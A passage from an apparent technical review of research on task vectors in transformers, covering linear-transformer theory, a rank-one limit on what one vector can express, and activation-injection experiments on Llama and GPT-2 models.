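$$X_\ell = X_{\ell-1} + A_\ell X_{\ell-1} M S_\ell, \qquad Y_\ell = Y_{\ell-1} + B_\ell Y_{\ell-1} M S_\ell$$

$$S_\ell = X_{\ell-1}^\top C_\ell X_{\ell-1} + D_\ell$$

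The entry of $S_\ell$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount that token $j$ receives from token $i$. The term with $C_\ell$ compares the contents of the two input halves. The term $D_\ell$ depends only on the tokens' positions, so a layer can use it to move information between fixed positions. As before, the mask $M$ hides the end token.

### Joining each input to its answer

When a prompt has no arrows, the first layer can't move any answers by comparing token contents. Answer tokens have an empty input half, so every comparison with them gives zero, and the tokens that do match contain no answer to copy. Only the positional term can bring $x_i$ and $y_i$ together in this layer.

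In the solutions that Dong and colleagues identify, $D_\ell$ applies the same $2 \times 2$ block to every demonstration and a separate block to the query and the end token. The first layer copies $x_i$ to the position of $y_i$ and $y_i$ to the position of $x_i$, so both positions hold the full demonstration. It also copies the query $x_q$ to the end token. The prompt then has the format that von Oswald and colleagues used, with input and answer in one token, and the remaining layers can run GD++, their variant of gradient descent.

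Besides moving information, the first layer can compare the inputs with one another and rescale them, which is the part of GD++ that needs no answers. Dong and colleagues call this a half-step.

### What the arrows receive

With prompts of the form $x$, arrow, $y$, the family of solutions has two further terms:

$$D = \mathrm{diag}(\Lambda_1, \dots, \Lambda_1, \Lambda_2) + \mathrm{diag}(\Lambda_3, \dots, \Lambda_3) + \Lambda_4 \otimes \Lambda_5$$

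Here $\mathrm{diag}$ places small blocks along the diagonal of a large matrix, and $\otimes$ builds a large matrix from scaled copies of a small one. The $3 \times 3$ block $\Lambda_1$ appears once for each demonstration and joins its input to its answer as before. $\Lambda_2$ does the corresponding job for the query, and $\Lambda_3$ only rescales what an arrow already contains. The last term writes task vectors. $\Lambda_5$ sends inputs and answers to arrow positions, and $\Lambda_4$ sets how much of each demonstration goes to each arrow.

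Let $X$ and $Y$ now hold just the demonstrations' inputs and answers, and let $\beta_i$ list the weights with which arrow $i$ receives them. After the first layer, arrow $i$ contains

$$z_i = (\alpha_1 X\beta_i,\; \alpha_2 Y\beta_i)$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are fixed scale factors. As an example, let $W$ have the rows $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, and let the last arrow take half of each of two demonstrations. With all scale factors set to 1, the first layer does the following (the two earlier arrows receive sums of their own):

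| Token | Input half and answer half at the start | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) and empty | (1, 0) and (2, 1) |
| $y_1$ | empty and (2, 1) | (1, 0) and (2, 1) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) and empty | (0, 1) and (0, 3) |
| $y_2$ | empty and (0, 3) | (0, 1) and (0, 3) |
| query | (3, 1) and empty | (3, 1) and empty |
| last arrow | empty and empty | (½, ½) and (1, 2) |
| end token | empty and empty | (3, 1) and empty |

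The arrow contains an example of the task that was not among the given demonstrations. The example is correct because $W$ maps $(½, ½)$ to $(1, 2)$. If the answers are noiseless, any weights $\beta$ produce a correct example, since $Y\beta = WX\beta$.

To use the vector, we overwrite the arrow in a run that has only a query. The second layer compares the query at the end token with the arrow's input half and returns that multiple of its answer half:

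$$\hat y \propto Y\beta\,(X\beta \cdot x_q)$$

For the query $(3, 1)$, the comparison gives 2 and the prediction is $(2, 4)$. The two original demonstrations would have given the right answer, $(6, 6)$. Every prediction from the vector is a multiple of $Y\beta$, so the vector can't reproduce most matrices $W$.

If the inputs are Gaussian and the weights $\beta$ are fixed in advance, the weighted sum $(X\beta, Y\beta)$ is exactly as informative as one fresh demonstration, however many demonstrations the model adds up. This is because $X\beta$ is itself a Gaussian vector with the same distribution as one input, apart from its scale. Noise in the answers doesn't change the result, because adding random inputs makes the signal and the noise grow at the same rate.

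### What the theorems prove about training

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the expected squared error and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the inputs. The theorems consider weights for which every $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity, every $C_\ell$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and every $D_\ell$ has the form given above. Within this family,

$$\inf \sum_{H} \|\nabla_H \mathcal{L}\|^2 = 0$$

where $H$ runs over all the matrices $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$, $C_\ell$ and $D_\ell$. In words, some weights of this form bring the gradient of the loss as close to zero as we like. A point where the gradient is exactly zero is a critical point, and gradient descent stops there.

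The proof relies on symmetry. Shuffling the demonstrations doesn't change the expected loss, and neither does rotating all the inputs once they have equal variance in every direction. So for any small change that takes the weights out of the family, some small change within it lowers the loss at least as fast. Gradient descent that starts in the family can therefore keep lowering the loss while staying there.

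The theorem doesn't show that training finds these weights, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points. It doesn't rule out better solutions of another form or describe what happens when training starts from random weights. Taken literally, the equation above holds even for a network whose weights are all zero, because changing any one matrix leaves the output at zero.

In the final abstract, Dong and colleagues claim that their loss-landscape analysis shows task vectors "naturally emerge" in linear transformers. But in the preprint, their proof for prompts with arrows uses a smaller family that omits $\Lambda_4 \otimes \Lambda_5$, the term that writes task vectors, and they then note that the full family contains the smaller one. The proof therefore establishes that the gradient can vanish when the arrows are empty.

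An arrow token is useful only if both its halves contain something, so its contribution to the prediction is a product of the weights that write inputs there and the weights that write answers. If all these weights are zero, changing only one kind has no effect, so gradient descent would never start to fill the arrows. If the weights start at random values, the arrows already contain mixtures of the demonstrations at the first step, and training only has to preserve them.

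### The best weights make the arrows redundant

For two layers, Dong and colleagues also work out which weights $\Lambda_4$ are best, assuming that the first layer only moves information. Any minimum of the loss has to satisfy

$$\Lambda_4 \Lambda_4^\top = \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(I_n, 0)$$

for some number $\lambda$. Row $j$ of $\Lambda_4$ lists how much of demonstration $j$ each arrow receives. The last row, which belongs to the query, must be zero, so the query stays out of the arrows. The other rows must be perpendicular to one another and equally long.

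This condition determines what the arrows contribute together. The second layer adds up all the demonstrations it finds, including the artificial ones, and the artificial ones give

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} (Y\beta_i)(X\beta_i)^\top = Y\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\beta_i^\top\Big)X^\top = \lambda\, YX^\top$$

But $YX^\top$ is what the original demonstrations already supply. If the second layer gives them the weight $a$ and the arrows the weight $b$, the prediction is

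$$\hat y = (a + b\lambda)\, YX^\top x_q$$

The loss depends only on the total $a + b\lambda$, so a model that leaves the arrows empty ($\lambda = 0$) can do just as well by raising $a$. The condition therefore doesn't require a model to write to the arrows, but it specifies how the model should write to them if it does. Any other mixture of demonstrations would be worse, because it would count some directions in the data more than others.

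We can also use this formula to see how much one vector is worth. Suppose the entries of $W$ and $x$ are independent standard Gaussians. With the best total weight, the expected error, as a fraction of the error from always answering zero, is

$$\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}$$

For $d = 4$, this is 14% with 30 demonstrations and 83% with one. Using only one arrow from the 30-demonstration prompt would also leave 83%, even with ideal rescaling, although the arrows together contain all the necessary information.

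### A spare copy of the demonstrations

Dong and colleagues propose that a model fills the arrows, even if they don't lower the loss, as a backup for when tokens go missing. They train the model with token dropout, which keeps each token with probability $p$ and erases it otherwise.

After the first layer, the positions of $x_i$ and $y_i$ each hold a copy of the demonstration. With $p = 0.9$, dropout removes both copies in one run out of a hundred and only one copy much more often, which makes the size of the prediction fluctuate. If a model divides the total weight on a demonstration equally among $k$ copies that survive independently, the variance from dropout falls to $1/k$ of what it would be with one copy. An additional copy at an arrow therefore lowers the loss.

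Copying one demonstration to each arrow would achieve this, but it isn't the best arrangement. Dong and colleagues show that the best weights for the $n$ demonstrations are proportional to the matrix $\Lambda$ that minimises

$$c_1 \sum_{i,j} \Lambda_{ij}^4 + c_2 \sum_i \|\Lambda_{i,:}\|^4 + c_3 \sum_j \|\Lambda_{:,j}\|^4 + c_4 \|\Lambda\Lambda^\top\|_F^2$$

while the squares of its entries sum to 1. The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ are never negative and depend on $p$ and the other weights. The term with $c_1$ grows when a few entries hold most of the weight. Those with $c_2$ and $c_3$ grow when some demonstrations or some arrows have a larger share than others, and the one with $c_4$ when the rows overlap, as in the case without dropout.

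With three demonstrations and four arrows, one matrix minimises all four terms at once. All its entries have the same size, and their signs are

$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column describes one arrow. One arrow holds the sum of the demonstrations, and the other three hold differences, such as $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ together with $y_1 - y_2 + y_3$. In a linear task, both sums and differences of demonstrations are valid demonstrations. For word pairs such as "hot → cold" and "up → down", it is less clear what their difference would demonstrate.

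Developers don't always use dropout when they train large language models. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb the hidden states much as dropout does, and so encourage the same redundancy. That seems doubtful, because the derivation depends on removing demonstrations at random, and neither of them removes any.

### Simulations with four-dimensional inputs

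Dong and colleagues trained linear transformers with up to three layers on tasks with $d = 4$ and between 5 and 30 demonstrations. They restricted $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ to multiples of the identity but left $D_\ell$ free and initialized it randomly. The models therefore had to learn how to move information between positions, but not the rest of the algorithm. For each setting, they trained 40 models and reported the lowest loss. This is a sensible way to estimate the best possible solution, but it doesn't measure how often training finds that solution.

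Models trained with arrows reached nearly the same loss as models trained without them, as expected if the arrows are redundant. Both did worse than models with the same number of layers that received each input and its answer in a single token, but better than such models with one fewer layer. This fits the claim that the first layer mostly joins each input to its answer and contributes half a step of gradient descent.

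The researchers then copied the hidden state at the last arrow after the first layer and injected it into a run with only a query. The vector did about as well as an ordinary one-demonstration prompt, although it came from a prompt with at least five demonstrations.

This agrees with the theory, but the test is easier than it sounds. The test tasks were all of the form $W = w_1 w_2^\top$, so every right answer and every prediction from the vector is a multiple of $w_1$. The researchers also rescaled predictions and answers to length 1 before comparing them, so only the sign of a prediction can be wrong. For random Gaussian vectors in four dimensions, one demonstration gives the right sign about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

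Any weighted sum of the demonstrations would have matched one demonstration here, for the reason given earlier about Gaussian inputs. The result is therefore good evidence that the trained model writes some such sum at the arrow, but little evidence of which weights it uses. It also can't support the dropout explanation, because the preprint's training settings don't include dropout. They do include a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which should shrink unused ones. Perhaps the arrows keep some of their random initial contents because those contents don't affect the loss.

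### Causal attention and the end token

In the linear model every arrow can attend to the whole prompt, but in a language model it can attend only to what comes before it. This changes the best weights considerably. With two demonstrations and three arrows, the first arrow comes before any answer, the second can store only demonstration 1, and the third can store both. The rows of $\Lambda_4$ for the two demonstrations are then $(0, p, q)$ and $(0, 0, r)$, which are perpendicular only if $qr = 0$. If both rows are to have the same non-zero length, $r$ can't be zero, so $q$ must be. The last arrow then contains only demonstration 2. The same argument works for any number of demonstrations, so without dropout, minimising the loss doesn't lead a causal linear model to combine examples in one vector.

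Dong and colleagues find that, with dropout, a causal mask makes the weights decay from later demonstrations to earlier ones. A rough explanation is that the last demonstration has only one arrow after it, so its whole backup must go there, while the first can spread its backup over all the later arrows. The last arrow therefore does combine the demonstrations, but recent ones dominate.

The causal mask also affects how strongly the model relies on the vector. In the linear model, an injected vector counts as one demonstration among many, so if the prompt shows a different task, the model should follow the prompt. Hendel and colleagues found the opposite in a language model, which mostly performed the injected task. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and attribute it to causal attention, since only the last arrow can gather information from the whole prompt. This explanation is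 reasonable, but their theory still doesn't cover one of the most striking results about task vectors.

Ordinary prompts also lack the extra end token, so the model answers at the last arrow instead. Dong and colleagues prove that any single-head model with an end token can be matched by a two-head model that has no end token and hidden states twice as large. The two models give the same output. In the two-head model, the last arrow stores both its own contents and those of the missing end token.

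But the equivalence doesn't extend to injection. In the version without an end token, the last arrow's hidden state holds the task vector in one half and a copy of the query in the other. If we overwrite the whole state after the first layer, we also replace the query, and the model answers the dummy query from the run that supplied the vector. To make injection work, we would have to replace only the half that holds the task vector. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, overwriting the whole hidden state worked, so the later layers must have got the new query from elsewhere.

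The assumption that inputs and answers occupy separate halves of the hidden state seems less important. Dong and colleagues show that, for prompts without arrows, both can start in the same half as long as the other half is empty. The first layer then moves each input into the empty half at its answer's position, which restores the separate format.

### The disagreement over arrow tokens

Yang and colleagues found no task vector at the arrows of softmax transformers, whereas Dong and colleagues found one in linear transformers. They disagree partly because they define success differently. Yang and colleagues require a vector to perform nearly as well as the full prompt, and Dong and colleagues compare it with one demonstration. By the formula above, the linear model's vector leaves 83% of the error, while a prompt with 30 demonstrations leaves 14%, so the vector would fail Yang and colleagues'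 test.

Conversely, a vector worth one example could look close to chance in Yang and colleagues' plots. Their main regression task has six weights, so one exact demonstration would remove only a sixth of the error if the weights came from a single Gaussian. Their clustered weights probably make a demonstration more informative than that, but the drop in error could still be small.

Averaging over 50 prompts, as Yang and colleagues seem to have done, makes such a vector even harder to find, because a weighted sum of demonstrations has no part that stays the same across prompts. If we reverse the signs of all the inputs and answers in a prompt, it still shows the same task, but the vector changes sign, so vectors from many prompts mostly cancel. The average of 50 is still a correct example of the task, but it is only about a seventh as long as one prompt's vector and may be too small to detect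 among whatever else the hidden state contains. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by using one prompt at a time and rescaling the vector.

By the same reasoning, the vectors that Yang and colleagues did find, at the answer tokens of prompts without arrows, can't be just sums of inputs and answers. Those vectors improved with averaging, so they have a part that depends on the task but not on the particular examples. Sums can't produce such a part when inputs and answers are both centred on zero, but products can, since $x_i y_i$ averages to $w$ for standard Gaussian inputs. Sums of English word pairs could also have such a part, because word embeddings have no reason to average to zero over the words in a task.

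In Yang and colleagues' models, the arrow must also hold the answer to the preceding input. Dong and colleagues train the prediction only at the end token, so their arrows need to hold only the task vector. Softmax attention might also matter. A softmax head can easily write an average of the demonstrations at an arrow, but its weights are always positive, so it can't by itself turn a negative match with the query into a negative answer.

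No experiment has separated these explanations. A direct test would be to add an empty token after each arrow in the softmax model and train the model to predict at that token, leaving the arrow free to store information. Injecting the arrow's hidden state from a single prompt, and comparing the result with one-demonstration performance rather than chance, would then show whether softmax models form the same kind of vector. The reverse change, training the linear model to answer at every arrow, would test the same explanation.

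## What can a vector that acts as one example not express?

If a task vector acts as one demonstration, it should fail on any task that one demonstration can't specify. Dong and colleagues derived such a limit for their linear model and then looked for it in pretrained language models.

### A map of rank one

In matrix form, and apart from a scale factor, the linear model's prediction from the artificial demonstration $(X\beta, Y\beta)$ is

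$$\hat y = W' x_q, \qquad W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Every column of $W'$ is a multiple of $Y\beta$, so $W'$ has rank one. Every prediction therefore lies on the line through $Y\beta$. The original demonstrations give $YX^\top = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, whose rank can be as high as the number of demonstrations or $d$, whichever is smaller.

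Dong and colleagues add that the limit extends to deeper models. More layers can make the multiple of $Y\beta$ depend on the query in a more complicated way, but the direction stays the same because no other token supplies an answer.

### Swapping two words

Consider a task that has to work in both directions, so that $x$ becomes $y$ and $y$ becomes $x$. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix $W$ can do this for non-zero vectors only if $x = y$ or $x = -y$. A short proof starts from the fact that $Wx$ and $Wy$ lie on the same line. Since these are $y$ and $x$, we have $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and therefore

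$$x = Wy = c\,Wx = c\,y = c^2 x$$

So $c$ is either 1 or −1. Both values are possible, since $W = xx^\top/\|x\|^2$ works when $x = y$ and $W = -xx^\top/\|x\|^2$ works when $x = -y$.

Now take $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as the two words, with one demonstration for each direction. The two demonstrations together give the right map:

$$YX^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

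A vector that gives each demonstration the weight ½ contains the single example $(½,½) \to (½,½)$. Its map is

$$W' = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which returns $(¼,¼)$ for both queries, an equal mixture of the two answers. The combined example is a correct example of swapping, but it is an equally correct example of copying, so nothing in the vector tells the two tasks apart.

This failure depends partly on the weights. If the vector contains the difference between the demonstrations, it acts as the example $(1,-1) \to (-1,1)$, and the query $(1,0)$ gives $(-1,1)$. The correct output is $(0,1)$, but a language model only has to give the right token the highest score, and the second entry is the larger one. If the network also adds the query to this result, it gets exactly $(0,1)$. It then also maps the query $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$.

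Dong and colleagues' linear model keeps inputs and answers in separate halves, but a transformer carries the query forward by addition. With this addition, a single rank-one map could swap the case of every letter in the alphabet if each capital differed from its small letter by the same vector and the midpoint of each pair were perpendicular to that vector. The proof's limit on what $W'$ can do alone therefore does not extend to a whole network that uses one vector.

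### Joining a task with its inverse

To test the limit, Dong and colleagues built "bijection tasks" by joining a task with its inverse. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch each letter to the opposite case. They used the open language model Llama-7B and took each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations. They reported results from the best layer for each task, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the failures.

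| Task | Each direction separately, with demonstrations | Each direction separately, with the vector | Joined, with demonstrations | Joined, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ↔ A | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.91 and 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English ↔ French | 0.83 and 0.82 | 0.84 and 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English ↔ Italian | 0.84 and 0.82 | 0.78 and 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English ↔ Spanish | 0.92 and 0.89 | 0.88 and 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
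| go ↔ going | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| go ↔ went | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.91 and 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| go ↔ gone | 0.82 and 0.94 | 0.82 and 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| dog ↔ dogs | 0.88 and 0.94 | 0.78 and 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The vector did badly on all eight joined tasks but well on copying and antonyms, which also work in both directions. Dong and colleagues match these exceptions to the two cases their proof allows, treating copying as $x = y$ and antonyms as $x = -y$.

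Joining the tasks lowers average accuracy over the eight tasks from 85% to 42% with the vector, but also from 92% to 69% with the demonstrations in the prompt. On three of the joined tasks (go ↔ went, go ↔ gone and English ↔ French), the model reaches only 52 to 55% even with the full prompt, which has no rank-one limit. Whatever makes those tasks hard with the full prompt may also explain much of the vector's failure. Letter case and go ↔ going are better evidence of the limit, because the model does those joined tasks well with the full prompt but not with the vector.

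Dong and colleagues describe the vector's predictions as nearly random between the two directions. In the letter task, for example, it usually produced the right letter but did not reliably produce the right case. Either a vector that mixed both directions or one that contained only a single direction would do this. If the vector performed one direction at its usual accuracy and always failed on the other, it would average 42% over the eight tasks, the same as in the experiment.

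Scoring the two directions separately for each vector would distinguish these explanations. A one-sided vector is plausible. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) similarly found that hidden states from prompts for two-step tasks, such as naming a country's capital and writing it in lower case, sometimes carried one step much more strongly than the other. A blend is also plausible. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) studies task vectors from prompts that mix several tasks, such as translating numbers into French and into German. But an input in those mixed prompts can have more than one right answer, whereas in a joined task the input determines the right answer.

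### The limit rules out too much

Taken literally, the rank-one limit would also rule out most of the tasks on which the vector succeeds. If every prediction is a multiple of one vector, only two tokens can receive the highest score, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Capitalising the alphabet requires 26 different answers, yet the vector scored 0.91. Llama-7B therefore can't be using the vector as a rank-one map, even on the simple tasks.

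The two exceptions, copying and antonyms, both need more than a rank-one map. A rank-one map can copy one word, but copying 26 letters with independent embeddings takes a matrix of rank 26, so the vector's score of 0.98 on copying is evidence against the rank-one account. Treating antonyms as $x = -y$ assumes that the model gives them opposite embeddings. This is doubtful because "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings. Even if the assumption were true, reversing many independent embeddings would take a high-rank matrix.

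Dong and colleagues also use saliency maps to support applying their linear theory to language models. These maps estimate how much each attention connection matters for the prediction by multiplying its weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. In layer 10, each answer token drew mainly on its own demonstration. In layer 12, just before the layer where injecting the task vector worked best, the last arrow drew on all the answers. This order matches the theory, but any mechanism that gathers information about the task from the demonstrations could produce the same pattern.

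If the vector instead only selects an operation stored in the weights, as in Gibson and colleagues' model of Markov chains, the rank-one limit does not apply. The later layers are nonlinear and can apply whatever function they have learned, including one with a different answer for every country. This could also explain the exceptions. "Copy" and "give the opposite" are single rules that apply to every input, and both are common in ordinary text. A rule that turns "go" into "going" but "going" into "go" is much less common, so the model may have no single operation for the vector to select. With the demonstrations in the prompt, the model could still succeed by comparing the query with examples of the same form.

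### Injecting several vectors

One vector supplies one direction for the answer, so several vectors should be able to supply several. Dong and colleagues tested this on prompts that already contained a few demonstrations. A prompt with $N$ demonstrations and a query has $N + 1$ arrows. They produced $N + 1$ vectors from separate ten-demonstration prompts and overwrote the hidden state at each arrow with a different one. For comparison, they overwrote the hidden state at the last arrow only. The figures below are for the joined tasks on Llama-13B.

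| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | One vector, at the last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The additional vectors raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. On Pythia-12B, another open model, the gain was below one point. On translation and grammar, injecting several vectors sometimes did slightly worse than injecting one. Dong and colleagues again point to causal attention, which makes the last arrow the most informative.

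These gains are weak evidence for a rank limit. The prompts already contained real demonstrations, so the model had other examples even when only one vector was injected. Using several vectors also adds information from more prompts and may average out some of their noise. Injecting the average of all the vectors at the last arrow would show whether these effects are enough to produce the gain.

The same experiment tests more directly whether a vector is equivalent to one demonstration. With only a query and a vector, Llama-13B reached 85% accuracy on grammar tasks, compared with 56% for an ordinary prompt with one demonstration. Accuracy was also higher with the vector on translation (74% vs. 58%), simple algorithms (86% vs. 74%) and the joined tasks (51% vs. 45%), and roughly equal on factual knowledge. Perhaps a demonstration distilled from ten is better than a typical one, as Dong and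 colleagues' newer phrase "representative demonstrations" suggests. But the linear theory with Gaussian inputs doesn't predict this advantage.

### Can a better vector get past the limit?

A vector may also fail because the extraction method misses information the task requires. Yang et al. avoided extraction by training vectors directly on each task's correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Over seven tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, one trained vector at the middle layer averaged 83.5%, compared with 37.8% for an extracted hidden state. Poor results from an extracted vector therefore don't show that a single vector can't do the task. Training one on a joined task, such as swapping letter case, would show whether the limit comes from the vector itself or from how researchers obtain it.

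Yang et al. also found that later layers acted on the vector almost linearly, as if it shifted the final hidden state of every query in the same way. This complicates the argument that those layers can apply any function. But much of the analysis concerned sentiment classification with two possible labels. In that task, a shift towards the label words can help every query, whereas a joined task needs different changes for different inputs.

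In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) tested two versions of GPT-2 on tasks from Dong and colleagues' collection, but tested each direction separately. Extracted vectors scored at most 10% on every task. Jhingran treats even one-way inflection as a mapping whose rank is too high for a fixed vector to express. This follows from the mathematics but conflicts with Llama-7B's score of 0.95 on go → going.

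Vectors that Jhingran trained for each task did much better:

| GPT-2-large | Ten demonstrations | Trained fixed vector | Change computed from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| go → going | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| go → went | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| going → go | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| went → go | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Antonyms | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The fixed vector scored more than three times as high as ten demonstrations on the went → go task. A vector worth only one demonstration could hardly do that. Because this vector was trained, the result doesn't show what the model writes by itself, but it does show that the later layers can use a vector for more than a single example would allow. The trained vector did worst on antonyms, which should be among the easiest tasks if $x = -y$.

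The last column comes from a small network that reads the query's hidden state and a summary of the demonstrations, then computes what to add. It beat the fixed vector on seven of nine tasks, which suggests that using the same vector for every query is part of the problem. But the network has 2.6 million trainable parameters, far more than a vector, so its advantage may come partly from its size. It scored close to zero on tasks it wasn't trained on, and Jhingran concludes that the summary selects an operation learned in training and doesn't specify how to perform a new one.

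*Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) also identifies the fixed vector as the problem and generates a new one for each query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use a simpler correction. They run the model on a set of queries with and without demonstrations, and fit a matrix that predicts the difference between the two final hidden states from the state without demonstrations. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods. They add the predicted difference after the last layer, so no later layer can adapt it to the query. The gain is therefore weak evidence about the limits of a fixed vector in a middle layer, where Dong and colleagues injected theirs.

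A task may also need several vectors because it has several parts. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks and found that complex ones relied on separate vectors for their subtasks. This would limit a single vector even if it could trigger a function of any rank.

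## Can a task be a direction added to the query?

One vector can serve many queries if the network adds it to each of them. Suppose that every capital's vector differs from its country's vector by the same amount $v$. That one vector then covers the whole task:

$$y \approx x + v$$

Adding the task vector to the query combines what all the answers have in common with what is specific to that query's answer. Because the sum includes the query, the predictions don't all have to lie on one line, whereas under the rank-one limit they did.

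### One offset for a whole task

Take two demonstrations in two dimensions, France (0, 2) → Paris (2.2, 2) and Japan (0, 0) → Tokyo (1.8, 0). The average difference between answer and input is (2, 0). We add it to two new countries and pick the nearest capital:

| Query | Vector | After adding (2, 0) | Correct answer | Nearest capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | Warsaw, at (2, 1.1) | Warsaw |
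| Singapore | (0, −1) | (2, −1) | Singapore, at (0, −1) | Tokyo |

A single offset $v$ can't map every country exactly to its capital, because Singapore is its own capital and needs an offset of zero. An offset also can't be exact when two inputs share an answer. In a country-to-language task, Austria and Germany both map to "German", but $x_1 + v = x_2 + v$ would require the two countries to have the same vector. The sum may still land closest to the right word, though. Antonyms are harder because, as Todd and colleagues pointed out, an offset that maps each word to its opposite and back must be zero.

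In word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single fixed vector, Paris − France + Poland comes out close to Warsaw. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found signs of the same arithmetic inside language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Medium, feed-forward networks in the later layers output a vector that turns a country into its capital. When the researchers added this vector to "Poland" or "China" outside the original prompt, the model answered "Warsaw" or "Beijing". They showed this for certain tasks that involve recalling a fact and answering with a single token.

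*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes that word2vec-style arithmetic works only in the part of the hidden state that holds meaning. It points out that a model's vector for "boat" also has to record that the word starts with "b" and looks like "coat". Its project page suggests that the difference Athens − Greece, computed in the part that holds meaning, may be the same vector that Merullo and colleagues found.

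### Concepts and words at right angles

None of this explains why training would produce such a vector. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), Bu, Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can produce one in a one-layer transformer if the data has the right geometry.

In their data, each of $K$ tasks has a concept vector $a_k$ and a word vector $b_k$. All of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Apart from noise, the inputs and answers for task $k$ are

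$$x = 0.1\,a_k \pm b_k, \qquad y = a_k \pm b_k$$

with the same sign in both. The answer is always the input plus $0.9\,a_k$. If $a_k$ stands for "capital", the plus sign might give Japan and Tokyo and the minus sign France and Paris. There is no third country, because the sign is the only thing that distinguishes one pair from another. To imitate ambiguous words, each word in a prompt also carries every unrelated concept with probability $1/K$.

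The transformer has one layer. Let $T_1, \dots, T_L$ be the token vectors of the prompt, with the query last, and let $\pi_l$ be the softmax attention weights. The model computes

$$h_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \pi_l\, W_V T_l, \qquad h = \frac{h_0}{\|h_0\|} + T_L$$

and scores every word in its vocabulary by the dot product of $h$ with that word's vector, rescaled to length 1. Bu and colleagues call $W_V$ the model's MLP, but it is a single matrix with no activation function. The nonlinearity comes from the softmax and from dividing by $\|h_0\|$.

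If attention delivers exactly $a_k$, the scores for the query "Japan" change as follows:

| Word | Vector before rescaling | Score from the query alone | Score after adding $a_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | $a_k + b_k$ | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Japan | $0.1a_k + b_k$ | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| capital | $a_k$ | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Paris | $a_k - b_k$ | −0.64 | 0.07 |

Adding the task vector makes the right answer score highest by a clear margin, even though the sum is $1.1a_k + b_k$ and not exactly $y$. Without it, the model would repeat the query.

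### How training finds the direction

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ start at small random values. Gradient descent then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Bu and colleagues mainly compare training on ordinary in-context prompts with training on single questions, such as "What is the capital of Japan?", in which the concept vector $a_k$ appears as one token among many irrelevant ones.

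The questions make the training problem much simpler. The attention sum leaves out the final token, so none of the tokens it sums contain $b_k$ for the query's task. The residual connection then adds the query, which already contains the correct $\pm b_k$. The answer needs only more of $a_k$, which only the concept token can supply. Training therefore strengthens attention to tokens that contain $a_k$ and makes $W_V$ amplify that direction, while $W_V$ hardly changes along $b_k$.

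The proof splits this process into two phases. At first, the strength of $W_V$ along $a_k$ grows linearly with the number of steps, and the match between queries and keys along $a_k$ grows faster and faster. Once $a_k$ dominates $h_0$, making $h_0$ longer has little effect because the model rescales it to length 1. From then on, $W_V$ grows only roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

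The trained model can then handle ordinary in-context prompts, even though it has never seen any. The query contains $0.1a_k$, which is enough for attention to match it with words that share the concept. Suppose attention weights the four words of two demonstrations equally, and both demonstrations have a plus sign. Their average is $0.55a_k + b_k$. Because $W_V$ amplifies only the $a_k$ term, almost pure $a_k$ remains after rescaling. The output is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, as in the linear model of Dong and colleagues, but the trained $W_V$ filters out whatever is specific to the examples, so the result is nearly the same for every prompt that shows the task.

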